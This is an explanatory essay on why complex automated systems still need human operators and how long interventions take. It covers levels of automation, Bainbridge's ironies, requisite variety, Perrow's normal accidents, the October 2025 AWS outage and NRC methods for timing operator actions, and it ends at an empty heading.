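# Human operators in complex automated systems: why they are needed and how much time they need to intervene

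## Operators, automation and what "in the loop" means

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it when the vehicle ahead gets too close. The driver's feet are off the pedals, but the driver still has to steer, watch the road and brake if the system misses something. A pilot flying on autopilot does much the same job, as do a controller in a power station, an engineer on call for a data centre, and a programmer who has set an AI agent to work (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using other software). *Operator* is the general word for a person responsible for watching an automated system and stepping in when something goes wrong.

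*Automation* took a while to define. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, a review for the American research organisation MITRE, recounts complaints that every definition depended on the system its author had in mind. In 1991, C. E. Billings of NASA gave the definition that became widely accepted: "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention". This definition is useful because it applies to a function rather than a whole machine. For example, cruise control automates keeping speed and distance, but not driving as a whole.

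An *intervention* is any act by which the operator stops, corrects or takes over an automated process. Touching the brake to cancel cruise control is an intervention, and so is refusing a step proposed by an AI agent. In a *takeover*, control passes from the automation to the operator.

In what engineers call *supervisory control*, a computer runs a machine for short periods under limited conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or controls it directly. Much of the early thinking came from undersea work in the 1970s, when divers were near the limits of safe depth and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them. In one experimental system at MIT, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, save the routine, and run it again by pressing a button. To take over, the operator pulled on the control stick. But the arm had moved under computer control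 while the operator's own handle had not, so their positions no longer matched. Even in this simple task, taking over included a separate step to resolve the mismatch before work could continue.

### In the loop and on the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. An operator is *in the loop* when the system waits for the operator's decision before it acts. An operator is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop*, or off it, when they take no part. The most quoted version of these definitions concerns weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted armed robots into those that fire only on a human command, those that a human can override, and those that need no human input.

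*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces this vocabulary to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty distinguished only two kinds of control system, those with a human in the loop and those without. The term "on the loop" came later. In 2020 Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the general in charge of North American air defence, told a Senate committee that his forces had to move from humans in the loop to humans on it to make decisions "at the speed of relevance". With the operator on the loop, the system no longer waits for a person, but an operator who objects has to do so before the action takes effect.

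DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the armed forces should drop the whole idiom, and two of his objections also matter outside the military. One is that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver who steers and switches the cruise control on and off is in the loop if the process is driving, but on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance. People who know the field disagree in this way about real systems. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot "calls plays" for them. One might put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

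His other objection is that the terms set no minimum for what the person contributes. Someone who approves every request without reading it is still formally in the loop. Human Rights Watch had already addressed this problem by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor had too little scope to make a practical difference.

Neither objection seems fatal. The terms still distinguish a system that waits for the operator from one that does not, provided one specifies which decision is meant. They don't show whether the operator has the time and knowledge to make that decision well.

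### Levels and stages of automation

The undersea research produced a finer scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the levels in 2000, and Gawron reprints their version. In paraphrase, it runs as follows.

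| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
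| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

The boundary between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the operator acts. From level 6 upwards, the action goes ahead even if the operator does nothing, so a distracted or slow operator has in effect agreed to it. Level 6 is the only level that includes a time limit, but the scale doesn't define how long the "limited time" should be. Veto periods of ten minutes and half a second both count as level 6, although an operator could use only the first. By levels 8 and 9, the operator may not even learn that there was something to stop, and so can hardly be described as on the loop.

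Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The ten levels above describe the deciding stage in particular.

Adaptive cruise control has moved along both scales and shows how they fit together. DiNapoli notes that the version Mitsubishi introduced in 1992 only warned the driver about objects ahead. It automated the first two stages, detecting an object and working out that it mattered, but left the driver to decide and act. That puts it at level 1 for decisions, or perhaps level 4 if a warning counts as a suggestion to brake. Current versions detect the car in front, compute the gap, select a speed, and work the throttle and brakes, so all four stages are automatic. They are at about level 7 for decisions about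 speed, because the car slows automatically and the driver finds out by feeling it slow. On a car with no other aids, steering is still at level 1, so a single number for the whole car's automation would hide most of these differences.

Other researchers have divided the range of automation differently. Gawron describes a five-step scale by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) and a three-level division used by aircraft operators: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight computer engaged for hours at a time. The three-level division sorts flights largely by how long the pilot goes without flying, not by who makes which decisions. Time without flying may be the better indicator of how ready the pilot is to take over.

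Researchers dispute how much any such scale predicts. Critics complained that the ten levels gave designers no guidance, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that Sheridan and Verplank never meant them to. More seriously, Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the predictions do not match real-life observations. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms face. The levels are best treated as a vocabulary for describing who does what, rather than as a way to predict how well an operator at a given level will perform.

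### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of the job that automation leaves to the operator. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be.

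Bainbridge observed that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. She held that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she gave no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. More important, designers can automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate, and the operator is left with the rest. In a process plant, for example, normal running might be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions are manual. No one chose these leftover tasks to suit human abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator carry them out.

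One task left to the operator is to check that the computer is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge argued that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. So the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether the results look acceptable, and if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". That is a little too strong as a general statement, because a person who could never have computed the right valve setting can still see that a tank is overflowing. But that check catches a bad decision only after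 it has had an effect. Bainbridge also doubted, based on a separate body of experiments, that people can keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

The other leftover task is to take over, and she argues that operators may lose the skill this requires. Experienced process operators who have to move a plant to a new output level make very few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its target. Under inexperienced operators, it swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. Such an operator may set the plant swinging on taking over, and will then have trouble telling whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of his or her own clumsy correction. Operators also take over when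 something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and less to do.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves much more from running it and seeing the results than from hearing about it in a classroom. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

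Even an operator with all the right skills and knowledge needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge pointed out that operators keep in mind their predictions, their decisions and what they expect to have to do next, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. As evidence, she noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Operators who have to take over from automation in a hurry get no such period, and can act only on minimal information until they have had time to check and think.

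The quarter to half an hour is a remark about working practice rather than a measurement, and Bainbridge cited no study for it. It comes from plants where conditions often change slowly, and a car is simpler to understand than a refinery. It also reflects how long operators liked to have, and they might have coped with less. The remark does show that experienced operators, who used their skills daily and faced no emergency, did not think they could take control as soon as they arrived.

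Bainbridge described monitoring as a very boring but very responsible job that gives operators no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also saw an irony in training. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to use their own intelligence where the instructions ran out. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training because their operators learn almost nothing from routine work.

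Bainbridge's paper is an argument, supported by scattered studies and by examples from industry, and most of the measurements that would test it came later. It contains three claims, which could be true or false independently of one another:

1. Nobody fully understands a complex system in advance. Designers therefore leave cases uncovered, and people have to be there to deal with them.
2. Those people need time to notice the trouble, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. If the harm comes sooner than that, their presence does not prevent it.
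3. Automation erodes both the time and the people. It can shorten the period in which an intervention would still work, and it wears down the attention and skill of whoever has to intervene.

Someone who rejects the first claim can treat the operator as a temporary expense until the engineering is good enough to do without one. If only the first two claims hold, there is an easy policy: automate as much as possible and keep a person on the loop for the rest. If all three hold, that policy leaves rare emergencies to a person whom the automation has made less able to handle them.

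## Why designers cannot foresee everything a complex system will do

To run without operators, a system would need a response ready for everything that might go wrong. The argument that engineers cannot provide all these responses has two parts. The first is mathematical and concerns what a controller with a fixed set of responses can achieve. It is sound, but it proves less than it may appear to. The second is empirical and concerns whether designers can know which responses to include.

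### The law of requisite variety

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published a limit on what any controller can do. In the plain wording of Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a controller can control something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it. As a formula:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(regulator)

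H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. For N equally likely possibilities it is the base-2 logarithm of N, so two possibilities give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. *Disturbances* are anything that can upset the system. The *regulator* is whatever responds to them, such as a thermostat, a computer or a person, and H(regulator) is the variety of its responses. *Outcomes* are the resulting values of whatever needs protecting, such as the temperature of a reactor. Ideally the temperature stays the same whatever happens, so H(outcomes) is zero.

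Suppose that extra water may flow into a tank at 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres a second, all equally likely. That is 2 bits of disturbance. The controller has a drain with two settings, closed or 2 litres a second, which is 1 bit of response. It can do no better than this:

| Extra inflow (litres a second) | Drain setting | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed | 0 |
| 1 | Closed | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

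Two outcomes remain, which is 1 bit, as the formula requires. The tank keeps filling half the time, and no way of using the two settings can hold the level steady in all four cases. A drain with four settings, from 0 to 3, could do it.

The short formula assumes that the system absorbs nothing by itself and that the controller always knows which response to choose. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* gives a version without these assumptions:

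H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

E, D and R are the outcomes, disturbances and responses. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without help. An overflow pipe that carries off 1 litre a second would give the tank 1 bit of buffering, and the two-setting drain would then be enough. H(R|D) is the controller's uncertainty about which response to choose for a given disturbance. If the gauge breaks and the controller picks a setting at random, this term is 1 bit and cancels the benefit of having two settings. The formula's minimum is then 2 bits of variety in the outcome, the same as leaving the drain shut, but working the drain at random actually gives 2.5 bits.

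The law of requisite variety is a theorem, so better engineering cannot overturn it. But a few crude responses are sometimes enough to cope with a fairly complex environment. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons even though it can only speed up or slow down its random movements.

More important, the law does not show that designers will fail to supply enough responses, since anyone who knows the four possible inflows can buy a drain with four settings. It implies only that a disturbance missing from the designer's list will get through, unless buffering or a response meant for something else happens to deal with it. Ashby applied the law to extremely complex systems in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958). He and Roger Conant later proved, in *Every good regulator of a system must be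 a model* (1970), that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. Gaps in the designers' understanding are therefore likely to become gaps in the controller, but finding out whether such gaps exist requires studying real systems.

### Faults that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The theory concerns systems with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Tight coupling means that a process has to finish within a certain time once it has started, which leaves little slack for containing a failure.

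*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, uses examples to show that a system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, people can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and the dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

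At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, because pockets of steam affected the instruments in a way the designers had not conceived of. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

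Designers probably miss such cases because failures can combine in too many ways to examine. If a system has 1,000 components and each can fail in one way, there are 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion possible sets of four. Nearly all of these will be harmless or obvious, but engineers cannot think through 41 billion cases to find the rest. A computer can check them only against a model of how the parts interact, and that model may leave out an important interaction.

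Perrow's theory explains only a small share of accidents. By his classification, the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and were not system accidents. His claim that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable is also hard to test, since a plant with a clean record may not have had its accident yet. Designers can also make systems simpler or less tightly coupled, as they did with air traffic control. The narrower point, that small failures can combine in ways nobody had considered, seems secure.

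A designer who listed every dangerous combination would still have to keep the list up to date. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a set of eighteen short propositions, the physician Cook argues that complex systems always contain several hidden flaws, each too small to cause an accident alone. The mix of flaws changes as organisations bring in new technology, rearrange the work and try to remove the flaws themselves. Cook warns that technology meant to eliminate frequent small failures can create rare large ones. Several other changes may occur before the first such accident, which makes it hard to see what the technology contributed. Cook gives no data, so these are the generalisations of an experienced practitioner. They seem plausible for software, which its makers may change every week.

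*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes what happens when events exceed the limits a system's designers planned for. A *brittle* system collapses quickly, while one with *graceful extensibility* can adapt, as a hospital emergency department does when it finds extra staff and changes its priorities after a mass-casualty event. How far a system can adapt depends on its *saturation*, the share of its capacity to respond that is already in use. A department with every bed and doctor busy may look efficient on an ordinary day, but it has no spare capacity to treat the casualties of a bus crash.

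Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. Staff make up for this by anticipating trouble and working around it. Because they succeed, others in the organisation don't see the brittleness and may cut the resources that made the workarounds possible. He relies on case studies, which show that this can happen but not how often. Still, a company that replaces its operators because nothing seems to go wrong could be making this mistake.

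### What testing can show

Finding very rare failures through testing takes an enormous amount of time, so designers cannot rely on it to reveal every dangerous fault they did not foresee.

If a system has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After such a run, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make the run less than 5% likely. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 100 operations without a particular complication, the risk of that complication could still be as high as 3%.

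By this rule, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years with a single machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that, at that failure rate, a tester should expect to wait 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

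A large fleet on the road or in the air can accumulate test hours faster. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate 3 billion hours in a little over eight years. But the public would be doing the testing, and the result would apply only if the software and the driving conditions stayed the same throughout.

Engineers have also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority answer. If three versions each run once a second, fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence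 would predict. Programmers working separately evidently make some of the same mistakes, perhaps because they find the same cases difficult.

Engineers can sometimes quantify software reliability. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year testing time falls to about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, holds that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

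Designers also have evidence other than test hours. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a record of no failures with everything else the analyst knows. This helps more with a familiar type of valve than with an interaction no one has thought of. Mathematical proof can cover far more cases than testing, but Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, thought it workable only if engineers design the system to suit it. Even then, the proof covers only the behaviour and conditions in the specification.

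### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted services for more than 14 hours. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

The fault was in automation that managed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied these plans, so that the service would keep working if one failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

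That night, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it ran, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old plans. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its own old one. The other Enactor then deleted that old plan, although it was now in use. The deletion removed every address for the database in that region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so a person had to repair them.

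| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The address record becomes empty and new connections to the database fail |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the address records as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key internal tools |
| 2:25 AM | The addresses are back; the system that manages physical servers starts to recover, then jams |
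| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting selected machines |
| 5:28 AM | The server-management system has recovered |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects failing health checks on the equipment that distributes network traffic |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off the automation that removes equipment after failed checks |
| 2:20 PM | AWS's stated end of the event |

The jam at 2:25 AM was a separate problem. The management system had to renew a registration, or "lease", with every physical server. There were so many servers that attempts expired before finishing, and each expired attempt put more work in the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers tried several remedies before finding that restarting machines cleared the queues.

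New machines were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so some health checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The automation responded by removing working capacity, and the engineers solved this by turning the automation off.

Redundancy was part of the cause, since the race required more than one Enactor. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who extended Perrow's theory, had argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. We can't conclude that it did so here, because AWS doesn't report how often the spare Enactors had kept the service running. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage prompted discussion of redundancy, including whether to spread systems across several regions.

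AWS had designed this automation to recover from a wide variety of problems and still missed a race between two programs. That is a well-known kind of bug, and a second check just before the overwrite might have prevented this one. But the argument from incomplete understanding requires only that designers will miss some faults, even if each one could have been foreseen.

The outage is weaker evidence that operators prevent harm. Connections failed as soon as the record became empty, so the engineers had no time to prevent the failures. They took 50 minutes to find the source and 2 hours 37 minutes to restore the addresses, which shortened the outage. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

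### Whether operators understand the system any better

The main objection to relying on operators is that they understand the system no better than its designers. They learn from manuals and watch instruments that the designers made. Woods and John Allspaw, introducing a 2019 issue of ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, write that people dealing with outages commonly say, "I didn't know it worked that way." Each person has a different, partial picture of a large system. An operator who doesn't know which response to choose may do worse by acting than by doing nothing, as with the broken gauge on the tank.

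The objection is correct about understanding in general, but the operator has a narrower task than the designer. Designers have to anticipate every combination of faults that might matter, while operators have to deal only with the one that has occurred, which they can examine. The engineers at AWS needed to find out that an address record was empty and fill it in again, which they could do without having imagined the race between the Enactors beforehand.

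Operators can also use information from outside the model built into the automation. They can telephone a colleague, listen to a strange noise or ask whether an instrument's reading makes sense. At Three Mile Island, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had a crucial insight. Without it, the whole core could have melted. The newcomer may have found it easier to question the explanation that the others had been working with. Teams can also question their own explanations. Woods and Allspaw describe a study by Marisa Grayson in which engineers investigating faults considered several explanations and sometimes overturned one they had thought confirmed.

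People can then improvise a response. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticise their own field for treating variation in human performance as a defect to remove through training, procedures and automation. They call it "an indispensable asset", because work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it, and somebody has to adjust for the difference. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams in heart surgery found that a new monitoring system made it hard to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so they devised an elaborate way of setting up the display before each operation and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

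This is an example of useful variation, but people also vary by forgetting steps and pressing the wrong button. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variation "within acceptable limits" by finding out why people work as they do. They do not measure how often departures from procedure help or hurt, so their argument supports leaving operators some freedom but does not show how much.

Stopping the process requires the least understanding. A worker who sees boxes piling up can halt a conveyor without knowing whether the cause is a jammed roller, a broken sensor or a software fault. Stopping works only if the system has a *safe state*, a condition it can reach and hold without human help. A car can usually reach one by stopping at the roadside, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. Stopping doesn't always need a person, because designers can automate it wherever they can specify the signs of trouble.

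These abilities answer the objection only when operators can find out what is happening and can change it. Before two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer had not told pilots or airlines about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The pilots' adaptability was of little use without this knowledge, and Hollnagel and Dekker judge that the pilots had little chance against the software.

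People are not the only possible source of such help. An AI agent that can read logs, test explanations and write repairs now has some of the capacity to adapt, although Woods and Allspaw called people its "unique source" in 2019. The argument supports having a responder that does not share the automation's blind spots. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs show that separately built software may not meet that condition. Operators may also fail to meet it if everything they know about the system comes from its designers.

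All of this takes time, and Woods lists responses too slow to keep up with events as one way systems break down. Perrow saw a related conflict in how companies organise control. Tight coupling requires immediate, centralised decisions, while unexpected interactions require decisions by the people closest to the process, who can best work out what is happening. He found no clear way to have both without massive redesign and the resulting inefficiency.

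## The steps of an intervention and how to add up their time

In the AWS outage, engineers took 50 minutes to find the fault and another 1 hour 47 minutes to restore the missing addresses. Other interventions also have a period of working out what is wrong and a period of putting it right, and one can divide them further into five steps. The operator notices the trouble, understands it, decides what to do and acts, and then the system responds. The intervention prevents the harm only if

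time available > noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system response

The *time available* runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when an intervention can still prevent the harm. The sum on the right is the *time required*.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, uses a version of this sum in *human reliability analysis*, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) uses the same steps, except that it counts the system's response as part of acting and adds coordination between teams as a separate function.

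### What lengthens each step

The NRC lists dozens of things that take up time or add to it. These are some of them, sorted into the five steps:

| Step | What takes the time | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing an alarm or reading and confirming it | Poor visibility, unfamiliar displays, distractions elsewhere in the plant |
| Understanding | Combining several readings into a diagnosis | Readings that conflict or keep changing, an unfamiliar situation |
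| Deciding | Setting priorities and choosing a response | Several people who must agree, approval from higher up |
| Acting | Getting to the place, collecting tools, doing the work | A blocked route, a locked door, missing keys, too few staff |
| System response | Waiting for the process to reach a safe condition | Limits on how fast it can cool, drain or slow down |

Operators can fail at the first step even when it is easy. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes a training exercise in which 14 nuclear crews had to notice that a pump had stopped, and one crew missed the alarm. The alarm panel was dark beforehand, so there were no other alarms to distract the crews, and the trainers knew of nothing that should have made the pump's alarm hard to spot.

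Understanding is hard to speed up when the information does not exist yet. An operator who needs to know whether a pressure is rising or merely fluctuating has to wait for more readings. The system's response can also have a minimum duration that skill cannot shorten. A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) takes nearly 4 seconds to stop under hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, however quickly the driver reacts.

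Simply adding up the step times assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. A team can save time by overlapping steps, for instance by sending someone towards a valve while the others are still deciding whether to close it.

### The delay before the cue

The NRC's timeline starts when the trouble starts, which may be well before anyone could know about it. It uses two subtractions and additions:

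time available = total time window − delay before the cue

time required = diagnosis time + execution time

The *total time window* runs from the start of the event until the operators' action would no longer help. The *cue* is whatever prompts them to act, such as an alarm. *Diagnosis* covers noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding what to do, and *execution* covers the action and the system's response.

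Suppose a cooling pump stops and the equipment it cools will be damaged in 40 minutes. A temperature alarm sounds after 10 minutes, which leaves 30. The crew needs 6 minutes to diagnose the problem and 2 to start a backup pump, and the temperature takes another 4 to come down. The time required is 12 minutes, so there are 18 to spare. If the alarm sounded only after 25 minutes, the crew would have 3 minutes to spare.

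In the NRC timeline, the delay lasts until the operators acknowledge the cue, so a slow reaction to the alarm reduces the time available. An analyst who also adds this reaction time to the time required counts it twice.

### When to stop the clock

Analysts can also underestimate the time required by counting only the time needed to start an action, such as opening a valve. The NRC warns against this. If operators have to bring a reactor's pressure below a certain value, the time required includes the time it takes for the pressure to fall below that value, which is typically much longer than the time needed to start the cooldown.

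Stopping the clock at the operator's first movement is even worse, because people can move before they understand the situation. A driver can put a hand on the wheel when a warning chimes and only then look up to see why. A programmer can click "approve" on a command proposed by an AI agent without reading it. In both cases, the measured time shows little more than that the person noticed a prompt. It can even lead to ranking people in the wrong order, since a programmer who reads the command will look slower than one who doesn't.

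For the driver, a better end point would be when the car is stable and clear of the hazard. For the programmer, a study could occasionally insert a command that should be refused, and count only the reviews of people who catch it. The operator's first movement is a fair end point when they hardly need to understand anything, as with an emergency stop button, though the total must still include the time the machine takes to stop.

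### Feasible and reliable actions

Some nuclear plants rely on operators to leave the control room during a fire and work valves or circuit breakers by hand so that the reactor can shut down safely. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) guides the agency's staff in judging whether such plans would work. Under this guide, an action is *feasible* if a crew can complete it within the time available, and *reliable* if different crews can do so dependably under somewhat varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

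A plant can show feasibility by having a crew carry out the action against the clock, as realistically as possible. To show reliability, it needs time to spare:

demonstrated time + margin ≤ time available

The margin covers whatever the demonstration left out. In a real fire, a handwheel may be stiff, hoses may lie across the floor, and an operator may find it hard to see or talk through a breathing mask. Another crew may be slower than the one in the demonstration, and anyone may need time to correct a slip.

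In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how large the margin should be. One of their test cases was a fire that threatened a plant's cooling-water system. The assumed demonstration took 24 minutes: 5 to detect and locate the fire, 3 to call two operators to the control room and brief them, 4 for them to walk to their posts, and 12 to switch pumps, pull breakers, close a valve and check the result. The operators were following a procedure and had no puzzling fault to diagnose. The experts estimated that the same work would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. They disagreed most about closing the valve by hand, which had taken 4 minutes in the demonstration. Two allowed 5 minutes for it and another allowed 14.

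The panel decided that the time available should be at least double the demonstrated time. It relied mostly on judgement, because a search had found no directly relevant data. The NRC had wanted the number for a rule that it later abandoned. It published the exercise as an illustration of how to think about margins and stated that a factor of two was not a requirement.

### The probability of being too late

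To find out how often operators would still be late with a given margin, one needs to know how much their times vary. IDHEAS-ECA therefore treats both the time required and the time available as probability distributions:

P(T required > T available) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

F(t) is the probability that the operators have finished by time t, so 1 − F(t) is the probability that they have not. The density g(t) describes how likely the deadline is to fall near t. The integral averages the chance of missing each possible deadline, weighted by how likely that deadline is. If the deadline is fixed, the integral equals 1 − F(deadline).

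For the time required, the NRC recommends a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. This gives a long tail of slow responses, which fits what researchers have observed: most crews finish at around the same time, but a few take much longer. Two numbers describe the distribution. Half of all responses are faster than the *median*, and σ (sigma) measures the spread of the logarithms. With a fixed deadline,

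P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

Suppose that the median is 12 minutes and σ is 0.6. With 20 minutes available, ln(20 ÷ 12) is 0.51, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.85. About 20% of a bell curve lies above that point, so operators are too late about one time in five. Other deadlines give these results:

| Time available (minutes) | Probability of being too late |
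|---|---|
| 12 (the median) | 50% |
| 14.4 (the mean) | 38% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 60 | 0.4% |

The mean is higher than the median because a few very slow responses pull it up. If a designer allowed only the mean time, operators would be too late in 38% of cases. One response in 20 takes more than 32 minutes, over twice the mean. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that single-number estimates can hide the risk from this kind of variation.

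The NRC notes that crews are slow for many reasons, which often depend on the particular scenario. Fatigue and the time of day also matter, so a crew that is quick on Monday morning may be in the slow 5% on Thursday night. The slow 5% is therefore not a group of poor operators whom a company could retrain or replace.

Uncertainty about the deadline increases the chance of being late. If the time available is itself lognormal, with a median of 30 minutes and a σ of 0.3, that chance rises from 6% to 9%. With a median of 60 minutes and the same σ, it rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. Deadlines that come earlier than expected add more risk than later ones remove. In the NRC's worked example, using a fixed deadline cut the estimated probability of being late by a factor of more than 20, from 0.29% to 0.013%.

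Finishing in time is also not enough if the operators do the wrong thing. The NRC estimates the probability of such an error separately and combines the two:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(too late))

With a 5% chance of error and a 6% chance of being late, the operators fail about 11% of the time. Time pressure is included in the chance of error, so a shorter deadline can raise both probabilities.

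### Weak points of the method

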